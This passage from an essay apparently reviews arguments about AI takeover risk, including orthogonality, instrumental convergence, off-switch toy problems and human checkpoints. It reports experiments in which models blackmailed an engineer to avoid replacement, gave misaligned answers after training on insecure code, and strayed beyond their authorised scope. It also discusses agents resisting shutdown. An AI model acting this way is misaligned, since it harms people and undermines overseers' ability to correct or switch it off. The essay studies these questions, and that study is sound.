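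Moravec and Sutton are really discussing whether a world run by machines could be good. They largely agree with people who worry about AI that humans may not stay in charge. Of Carlsmith's six premises, they most clearly reject the last, that humanity's disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009), one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity, has no objection to strange beings replacing us and filling the galaxy, even if he couldn't begin to share their pleasures. But he denies that this would happen if we gave up control of the future. Beings who make discoveries and enjoy their lives will exist only if something that values such lives brings them about, and a machine that values only paperclips will make paperclips. He thinks that people who imagine a wonderful alien civilisation have unknowingly given it many of their own values.

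The argument does support the weaker conclusion that human extinction would be less bad if our successors were conscious and lived well than if we left nothing of value behind. But nobody can yet test whether a machine is conscious, and the roughly eight billion people alive today haven't agreed to be replaced.

The word "child" also suggests a family resemblance, but children get much of that resemblance from their genes. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argues that evolved drives are mostly what makes children kind and eager to fit in. He thinks crediting parents with this is almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code to write out, and says nobody knows what those lines are. An AI has no genes, so any resemblance to us has to come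 from its design and training.

### AI as humanity's pupil

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended the argument from training much more carefully in their 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering" (quoted in Byrnes).

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can set an example, reward and punish, but they can't directly change a child's brain. Even so, most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well, and most are reasonably kind. AI developers have much better tools. Gradient descent, the standard training method, directly adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the desired behaviour more likely. Developers can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly. Belrose and Pope argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill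 people, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuits behind the plan and reuse them for something that improved the model's performance.

The popular version is shorter:

1. Developers train AI on human writing and human feedback.
2. So it will have human values.
3. So it will be safe for humans.

The first premise, that AI is made from us, is true of today's language models, though developers also increasingly train them on tasks that software grades without human judgement. Each inference in the argument depends on a premise that the argument leaves out.

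### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Learning what people value is different from coming to value it. A con artist often understands his victim's hopes and fears better than the victim's friends do, and uses that knowledge to rob him. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, says that nobody ever disputed that AI will be able to work out what humans want, and that the hard part is getting it to care.

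Pope replied in the comments on Soares's post that this missed the point. He and Belrose were arguing about the order in which a system learns things. He said human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a system that gradually became more capable would be aligned before it could destroy civilisation.

This is a much better argument than the popular one, but it depends on what the training rewards. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in a comment on Byrnes's post. Suppose a model knows that its trainers press a thumbs-up button when they are happy with an answer. If the happiness and the button press always occur together during training, the model could come to pursue either the trainers' happiness or the button press, and both are simple ideas for a system that knows a lot about the world.

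Marks also points out that people reward answers that *look* good to them. A model can get a higher score by slipping in errors that its trainers won't catch, but only once it is clever enough to do this well. Further training could therefore teach a model that was honest early on to deceive. The order of learning Pope describes would protect us only if the early values survived the later training, or if developers stopped training in time. Marks does agree that it should be easy for AI to imitate human value judgements. He is very optimistic about systems that aren't much smarter than the smartest people, but worries about systems that are.

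Much of the argument between Soares and Pope is about evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people who understand this still use birth control. Soares expects AI to depart from its training in a similar way once it has more options. Pope considers the analogy nearly worthless because evolution and gradient descent work so differently. Birth control shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that understands this and wants something else, but it is very weak evidence about how often that will happen in machine learning.

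Belrose and Pope extend their case to superhuman AI by arguing that each generation of controllable systems can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, accepts this if each generation can align its successor. But developers might get useful work out of an AI without aligning it, so that it would still turn on them if it could. This approach could fail once the work became too hard for people to check, so controlling one generation wouldn't guarantee control of the next.

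Byrnes objects on different grounds. He thinks the most powerful AI will learn more like brains do, changing itself as it thinks, and that evidence from language models won't apply to it. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily erase it. Belrose replied in a comment on Byrnes's post that their arguments hold for almost any system whose network developers can adjust directly, and that developers could include this kind of learning in their experiments. Byrnes and Belrose disagree partly about which technology will produce the most powerful AI, and nobody can settle that yet.

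### Why having human values might not help humans

Even an AI that has human values, rather than only understanding them, might not care about humans. Two colleagues who want the same promotion are rivals because they share a value. Similarly, the desire to survive and do well favours whoever has it. An AI that copied human self-interest would look after itself, and it might need the same land and electricity as we do.

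Soares imagines training an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might copy his habits of thought so well that it reasons as he would in its place, concluding that it is obviously not human and should work out what it really wants before helping these strange creatures. Marks suspects that people learn to value cooperation partly because they have to deal with many others who are about as capable as they are. If AI systems dealt mainly with each other, the same process might teach them to care about other AIs.

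An AI wouldn't necessarily copy only our selfishness. Human writing is also full of concern for other people, and developers train their models to be helpful assistants. An AI that learned to value human welfare for its own sake wouldn't be our rival the way one that copied human ambition would. But both motives are human, so we can't tell which one an AI will have just from knowing that its data came from humans.

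Even people who care about others can be very dangerous. In Rwanda in 1994, ordinary people took part in killing hundreds of thousands of their fellow citizens, including neighbours. The killers' values were fully human. Belrose and Pope themselves say that many people are selfish and antisocial when they can get away with it.

Most people can't get away with doing much harm, because there are laws and other people are about as strong as they are. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) observes that even particularly evil people usually do nothing too terrible, since it isn't in their interests. She counts this as a reason for optimism about AI with imperfect values, but she expects incentives to work on a narrower range of values for more capable creatures. An AI with an average person's values and far more power than anyone else would be like an absolute ruler,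 and average people have a mixed record in that role.

The argument also covers only the AI systems that developers sincerely try to align. Byrnes would expect a catastrophic takeover even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it. A government might build an AI that cares only about winning a war, and someone else might build a dangerous one just to see what happens. His prediction also depends on whether well-behaved AI could contain the rest, which he calls very uncertain. But he is right that a method for making AI safe doesn't protect against systems built without it.

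### How close the values have to be

No training process will copy human values perfectly, so it matters how much error we can tolerate. Yudkowsky thinks we can tolerate very little, because losing one component of our values can ruin almost everything. He asks us to imagine a mind with nearly all of our values but no sense of boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about the *feeling* of discovery, but not about discovering anything, could fill the future with happy delusions. One that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

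Grace replies that these examples only show what happens when you remove a component entirely. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and a programmer writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Systems that learn from a great deal of data tend to make different mistakes. Grace once saw a computer-generated face made of neon green goo, but almost none of those she looked at from a popular website had anything blatantly wrong.

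She adds that human values vary from person to person, and that the same person might reach different values after thinking for longer. If an AI's values fell somewhere inside this range, the result needn't be worse than letting some other human decide the future. So somebody has to show that the error in alignment will be too large, not just that there will be some error.

Grace's reply works well against the claim that *any* error would be disastrous, but the comparison with faces is weaker when the AI is a powerful planner. A face generator produces faces like the ones it has seen, but a planner looks for whatever its values rate most highly, which could be very unlike anything in its training. A small error in those values that hardly matters in ordinary situations might matter a great deal in such unfamiliar ones. Grace also makes an important exception for training that accidentally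 produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could be almost anything, however closely it imitated the intended ones.

### Training on bad code

Researchers can now test some of this on real models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used 6,000 artificial coding tasks to train GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already learned from human writing and feedback, to write code with security holes. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the version published in *Nature*.

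The retrained model also behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code. On a particular set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. It sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts, and it sometimes gave violent advice in reply to other questions. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment" and found it in several models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

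GPT-4o had seen far more human writing than those 6,000 examples, yet the examples changed its behaviour broadly. So learning from humans doesn't fix a model's values in place. But the researchers chose to train it on harmful code, and about 80% of its answers to the selected questions still weren't misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect varies a lot from question to question. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which answers would go wrong, which suggests that developers might learn to spot weak points in advance.

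An optimist could also infer from the experiment that training a model in one kind of good behaviour might make it better in general, since training it in one kind of bad behaviour made it worse. That would fit Belrose and Pope's view that human values are easy for a network to learn. But Betley and colleagues don't know how the bad behaviour spreads, so it is too early to count on good behaviour spreading the same way.

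### Measuring what a model prefers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the values that models have without any deliberately harmful training. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

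P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two values into a probability. If the values are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If the gap is as large as the combined spread in the denominator, it picks the higher-valued outcome about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. A model with inconsistent preferences might prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, but fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a loop in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

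Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed. More reassuringly, they tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models have similar preferences and suspect that this comes from shared training data. If so, human writing does shape an AI's values, but it can produce values that very few of the writers would accept.

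Critics doubt that the method measures stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings don't replicate when a model is allowed to say it is indifferent. The original instructions allowed only "A" or "B", so a model with no preference still had to choose one.

The exchange rates between lives are especially delicate. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of saving N lives in a given country is a × ln(N) + b, and fitted a and b to the model's choices. If a is the same for two countries, the rate at which the model trades lives in country 1 for lives in country 2 is

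N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

Because the gap between the two values of b is in the exponent, a modest change in the model's choices can have a large effect on the rate. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how much this matters in practice. They put similar questions to five models in the course of different jobs, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post, and collected over 1.2 million choices across their experiments. The exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A shift of that size would turn ten to one into roughly four to one or 25 to one. The bias would still be there, but the number wouldn't mean much. (GPT-4o wasn't among their five models.)

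Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad order of the models' preferences held up across categories of outcome, but the finer rankings within a category often changed. In a separate test, they asked the models to compare countries on traits such as how democratic they are or how cool their people are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect context to matter less as models improve.

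A model's inconsistent choices could just be noise around a single set of values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) tests this. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, then under the usual kind of noise it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The paper reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, broke this rule on moral dilemmas, even after controls for the order and labelling of the options. The model may have several rankings and switch between them.

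People are inconsistent too, as *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) acknowledges, so inconsistency alone doesn't make a model unlike us. But if a model's preferences change with the task, we can't conclude that GPT-4o is consistently selfish, or that a model has absorbed human values because it gave decent answers in one kind of test.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

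A model's stated preferences might have little to do with its actions, which Anthropic tested in 2025. The research grew out of an earlier test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which Willison describes in *Agentic Misalignment*. The testers gave the model access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

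Anthropic put 16 leading models from several companies in simulated workplaces where they could read company email and act on their own. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of up to 96%. In some extreme scenarios, models took actions that could have led to a person's death.

These rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical ways when they had them. This set-up was artificial in the way that Uuk and colleagues criticise in many of the studies they graded. Anthropic knew of no cases in real use at the time. About a year later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

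Even so, all of these models had learned from human writing, and their safety training didn't reliably prevent the harm. Blackmailing someone to keep your job is also human behaviour, and it is common in novels and news reports. A sceptic may be right that the model was only continuing a familiar kind of story, but a model that does so with a real email account causes the same damage.

### Evidence that training works

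The models people use mostly behave well. AI companies reported low rates of misaligned behaviour in their 2026 system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. We would expect this if human data and feedback usually produce decent conduct, and it is evidence against the claim that training can't instil good behaviour at all.

A low failure rate is less reassuring when there are many chances to fail or when a failure would be severe. Even a tiny rate produces many failures over enough tasks, though most might be easy to contain. A low rate in tests is also weaker evidence about situations the tests didn't include, as the work on context suggests.

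Developers can also fix problems once they find them. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as autonomous researchers had mitigated all ten alignment failures they targeted. This supports Belrose and Pope's claim that AI can help control AI. But mitigating a failure may not eliminate it, and these ten were already known. A system that hid its motives well would be a harder test.

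In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught this and the company acted on them, which is good news. But OpenAI has as much experience as anyone in training models on human writing and feedback, and it still produced a model it wasn't willing to release.

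Developers who train a model on human writing don't have to explain honesty or kindness from scratch, as people expected to when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. This makes it much easier to give the model human-like values, which is a fair reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will act on those values rather than on the self-interest that human writing also describes.

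## "An intelligent machine will be kind, or will not want power"

Some people expect advanced AI to behave well whatever its training data contains. One group thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine will see what is right and do it. Another thinks the desire for power comes from evolution, so a machine won't have it. Both arguments are about the nature of intelligence, so if they were sound, they would apply even to machines built by careless developers.

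### Four premises for a benevolent machine

The argument that intelligence brings kindness needs all of the following:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone happens to think or want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being will discover them.
3. A being that discovers them will want to act on them, strongly enough to override its other wants.
4. Acting on them is good for humans.
5. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent machine will be good for humans.

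The argument that an intelligent machine will be kind is valid only with all four premises. If there are no moral truths, the machine has none to discover. If intelligence doesn't reveal them, a brilliant machine could be as wrong about ethics as a brilliant physicist can be. If the machine discovers them but doesn't care about them, it could behave just as it did before. And if morality doesn't favour humans, a perfectly moral machine could still be a disaster for us.

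Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths of this kind, supplies only the first premise, and a moral realist can reject any of the other three. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism.

Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit thought careful reasoning could reveal moral truths. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped our moral judgements by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those judgements matched truths that don't depend on us. She took this as a reason to reject moral realism, the view that such truths exist. A realist who finds her argument troubling should have a similar worry about AI, which starts from whatever judgements its training gave it. If those judgements are bad, better reasoning may just make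 the AI's bad conclusions more consistent.

Kant defended the third premise, holding that recognising a duty can move a rational being to act. Hume denied that reason alone can move anyone. Philosophers in the PhilPapers survey were almost evenly split on whether a moral judgement always brings some motivation. Those who say yes usually mean motivation that a stronger desire can defeat, which is much weaker than the argument requires. David Brink, a moral realist, thinks we can conceive of someone who knows what is right and doesn't care.

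Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what the moral truths are. Under Kant's ethics, it is wrong to treat rational beings merely as means, which would protect people. Under classical utilitarianism, we should produce as much happiness as possible, so it might be right to replace us with beings that get more happiness out of the same resources. Robert Nozick called a being like this a "utility monster" and used it as an objection to utilitarianism. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, notes that on some recent definitions only a morally bad outcome can be an existential catastrophe. On those definitions, our replacement wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if morality required it, even though we wouldn't survive.

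Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all four together only 24%. Even if a "sufficiently" intelligent machine would be kind, a machine might become intelligent enough to do great harm before it was intelligent enough to work out why it shouldn't.

### Pinker's argument from conversation

Steven Pinker offers a more modest route from reason to morality in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast. He agrees with Hume that reasoning doesn't supply its own goals. But he thinks that beings who need to persuade each other can't justify saying "only my interests count", because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". Each of them therefore has to grant the others whatever they insist on for themselves.

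This gives some reassurance about machines that depend on our cooperation, but much less about the ones people worry about, which can get what they want without persuading anyone or only have to *sound* impartial.

In the same conversation, Russell raised a puzzle about how an agent could come to have better objectives. An agent that changes its objectives should expect to fail at its current ones, so it seems to have no reason to change them. He added that people do change, since nobody is born with adult preferences. The puzzle therefore shows that being good at achieving a goal doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to look for a better one, but not that a machine could never improve morally.

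### Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis

The benevolence argument conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's 2012 defence of the thesis draws on Hume's view that beliefs never motivate without a desire. If that is right, learning a moral truth won't change what a machine wants. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine could have other desires strong enough to override them, be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them, or be designed so differently from us that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

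The orthogonality thesis claims only that a highly intelligent machine with unkind goals is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for sliding from this modest thesis to the much stronger claim that advanced AI is likely to be hostile. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't support the argument that intelligence guarantees kindness, because a single possible exception is enough to refute a guarantee.

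### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk is itself invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first is plausible only for *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth pursuing, and the second only for *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. A chess program, for example, has instrumental intelligence and can't question whether chess is worth playing, but it won't escape human control.

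The obvious reply is that a mind can reflect on a goal without dropping it. Parents who ask themselves whether they should go on loving their children judge partly by that love, and nearly all decide that they should. A machine that wanted only paperclips could understand moral philosophy better than any philosopher and use it to predict what philosophers will do. But when it asked whether to keep making paperclips, it could judge only by the number of paperclips. It could be argued out of its goal only if it also cared about something else, or if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, which is the disputed third premise of the benevolence argument.

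This reply doesn't answer the whole objection. People have many conflicting goals, so reflection often changes which ones win, and a machine trained on human writing might be more like a person than like the paperclip machine. A generally intelligent system may therefore not keep the goals it started with. This makes its behaviour harder to predict but not necessarily better, since reflection could also lead it to stop caring about people. The charge of ambiguity also applies only to the two-premise version of the case. Carlsmith needs the claim that some of the systems people actually build will have bad goals, not the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal.

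Thorstad raises a related complaint, which he calls the "wise fool" problem, that many models of dangerous AI assume a machine wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. He tested one of Russell's examples, in which a superintelligent system gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

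That is good evidence that a capable system need not interpret its instructions in a disastrously literal way, but weak evidence about what such a system would do, because models that can explain why blackmail is wrong have still used it in simulated workplaces. Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who expects a superintelligence to lack the motivation must argue for this rather than assume it. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to have the motivation must argue for that too.

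### Machines did not evolve to dominate

In a September 2019 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said that social animals evolved this drive because rank helped them survive and reproduce, but that machines have no such history and intelligence does not itself produce the drive. Pinker has similarly accused people who fear AI of projecting alpha-male psychology onto the idea of intelligence.

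People who make this argument are right that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate with it. A machine might pick up some ambition from human writing, but that would be an effect of its training, not its intelligence. But to get from "no drive to dominate" to "no danger", we need the premise that only a drive to dominate could lead a machine to take power, and this is false of people and organisations. A company can drain a river for its water without any wish to dominate the farmers downstream.

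The general version of this point is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. His list of useful intermediate goals included surviving, acquiring resources, preserving one's present goals and improving one's abilities. Russell illustrates the need for survival with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

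### The argument between LeCun and Russell

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Russell replied with a toy problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it succeeds, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever p is above 0, even though Russell put no hatred, ambition or survival instinct into the robot.

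LeCun answered that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. A safeguard does work in the toy problem. If harming the person carries a penalty of c, pressing the button is worth only 1 − c, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as c is greater than p. But it might still lock the door or lie about what it is doing, which the penalty doesn't cover. Richard Mallah objected that there are too many such caveats for anyone to add them all to the objective.

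Zador doubted that killing people would be the best plan, because they might retaliate. He said an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. People would have lost control of Zador's robot even though it wouldn't hate them or want to rule them.

LeCun made a better argument when he said that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. His example was orangutans, which are clever but not very social, and don't try to dominate. Orangutans do show that an intelligent animal can get by without seeking much power, but not what would happen if seeking power brought greater benefits. An orangutan can't plan a conquest and would gain little extra food from one.

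LeCun also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took it as proof that clever people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both accepted that an objective could have bad effects nobody foresaw. They were now arguing about whether people would correct it before it did irreversible damage, rather than about a drive to dominate. Yoshua Bengio, trying to summarise the debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk with human survival.

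Russell's toy problem shows that "no danger" does not follow from "no drive to dominate". But it is no guide to how often real machines would seek power, because he designed a world in which coffee is the only goal and one button removes the only obstacle.

### What a machine with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tries to work out how strong the pressure towards power would be. Like Thorstad, Gallow starts from the gap between what would be useful to an agent and what it will actually pursue. People who say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources often show only that resources would be useful to it, and then conclude that it will probably seek them.

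He then imagines a superintelligence called Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible desires. He favours no outcome in advance, and how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes another. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one is conquering the world and the other is dancing the Macarena.

With more options, or with several decisions in a row, Gallow does find some biases. Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a certain outcome can be wonderful or terrible. If her liking for each outcome has a standard deviation of σ, her expected utility for an act A has a standard deviation of

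σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to outcome W. A certain outcome has a standard deviation of σ, and a coin flip between two outcomes has about 0.71σ. If Sia chooses between two certain outcomes and one coin flip, with all the outcomes different and her desires normally distributed, she will pick each certain outcome about 35% of the time and the coin flip about 30%. That is a small bias, and it doesn't obviously favour a takeover, since an attempt to overthrow humanity might leave a great deal to chance.

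In many decisions, Sia is also somewhat more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Of the items on Bostrom's list, this one has the most support, but some philosophers dispute even this. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, because an agent that does so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it still has. A commenter on the paper's announcement replied that developers may well build AI that judges the future by its present values, roughly as people do. Such an AI would have a reason to stop anyone from changing those values.

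### Why keeping options open is sometimes favoured

Sia's remaining bias is towards choices that give her more choices later. This one matters most for AI risk, because a machine that has been switched off has no further choices. Suppose she faces this small decision tree:

- Switch off
- Stay on, and then choose between:
  - making paperclips
  - calculating digits of π

If Sia's desires are random, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of them require her to stay on, so she stays on two-thirds of the time. With nine activities to choose from instead of two, she would stay on 90% of the time.

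Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general theorem along these lines in 2021. They counted the ways to shuffle an agent's values among the possible outcomes. The values 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in the tree in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying on. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open.

But the result depends on how likely we assume each goal to be. The table uses the same tree and changes only what we assume about the agent's values.

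| Assumption about the agent's values | Chance that it stays on |
|---|---|
| The three outcomes are equally likely to be its favourite | 67% |
| It values the two activities exactly alike | 50% |
| Values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and staying on costs 0.2 | 47% |
| Training makes switching off its favourite in 90% of cases | 10% |

In the second row, the agent has two activities available, but they are effectively one option to it. Thorstad uses this point against Turner and colleagues. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the number of outcomes is what matters, most agents will enter Dreamland, and people can protect themselves by building one. A sensible agent might notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. In that case, we can't predict what an agent will do just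 by counting outcomes, so we can't conclude from the count that agents will resist being switched off.

The last row is about training. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if we swapped the numbers, but it isn't just luck that he has them the right way round. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, far more ways of shuffling his values would lead to crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. For the same reason, we learn little about a trained agent from the number of possible goals that favour staying on.

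How reassuring this is depends on what developers train for. They don't pick goals at random, and nearly every job they want done requires the machine to be running. A realistic spread of goals might therefore favour staying on even more than the first row does, unless developers also succeed in training the machine to accept being switched off. Gallow thinks settling this requires careful empirical work on the desires that AI systems are likely to have.

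### From keeping options open to taking over

Even if a machine prefers to stay on, it doesn't follow that it would disempower humanity. Gallow points out that a bias towards having more choices isn't even the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with safety, so if she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play. Getting rid of people might also leave her with fewer choices to make, because other agents tend to force decisions on us.

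He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. If you ask someone for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

Turner and colleagues also define "power" in an unusual way in their theorems, as roughly how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever goals it might have. An agent that wants to save the whales would seek power in this sense, but could gain it without anyone else losing any. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the best strategies will tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of others.

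An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, deals with resources directly. They divide the universe into regions and show that an agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever that helps it elsewhere. If it does care about the region, it will still exploit it when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds this plausible but not very informative. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The model doesn't specify how much the agent cares about the region where humans live. The agent's designers would presumably make it care a lot, in which case it might bring resources into that region.

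Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this argument. An agent with strong preferences about our region would rearrange it to suit them, and its preferences might not match ours. Its designers would still have to solve the alignment problem of making it care about the right things.

These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly seek power over us. Bostrom called existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating one, and Gallow concludes that the biases he found give this view weak support at best. Suppose someone had assigned a 95% probability to Carlsmith's premise that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and Gallow and Thorstad persuaded her to lower it to 60%. If her other estimates stayed the same, her overall estimate of the risk would fall by more than a third.

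She shouldn't lower it much further on these grounds alone. Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but Carlsmith's premise is only about some of the misaligned ones. If 100 systems each had an independent 2% chance of seeking power in this way, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. Real systems share training methods and data, so their chances wouldn't be independent, and the true figure could be much lower. A single power-seeking system would also have to prevail over people and all the other machines.

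## "People will notice the danger and switch it off"

Even a machine that seeks power would have to take it from people who might see what it was doing. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, responded to the scenario of an AI wiping out humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. Steven Pinker gives a version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now*, where he imagines a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof Doomsday Computer and advises, "don't build one".

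Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The fullest version they found is a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Blake Richards and three other AI researchers. Their reconstruction comes down to this:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
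3. Therefore people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

The checkpoints include building the system at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shutting it down if it becomes a threat.

This is a reasonable argument that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that they *will*, which it would need to do to be a reason not to worry. For example, governments could have cut greenhouse gas emissions in any year since the 1980s, yet global emissions are higher now than they were then.

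Schmidt later became more worried, and in 2023 he called AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious users. An off switch does little to prevent harm if the person who controls it wants that harm to happen.

### From having a chance to using it

To use a checkpoint, people have to recognise the danger, agree to do something about it, act in time and succeed. Suppose the chances of these four steps are 80%, 70%, 70% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. These numbers are only illustrative. Multiplying them gives

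0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31

so the checkpoint stops the danger less than a third of the time, even though every step is likely to go well.

A defender of the argument will say that there are several checkpoints and only one has to work. If there are five, and each independently has a 68.6% chance of failing, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.686⁵, or about 85%.

But several checkpoints can all fail for the same reason. If a system behaves well whenever people test it, they may miss the danger at the fifth checkpoint as well as the first. Two rival governments that can't agree to stop this year may be no closer to agreeing next year. Suppose there is a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance that people recognise the danger and agree about it at every checkpoint, and that otherwise they do so at none. Each extra checkpoint then gives them another chance only to act in time and succeed.

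| Number of checkpoints | Chance of stopping the danger if all steps are independent | Chance if recognition and agreement are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 53% | 45% |
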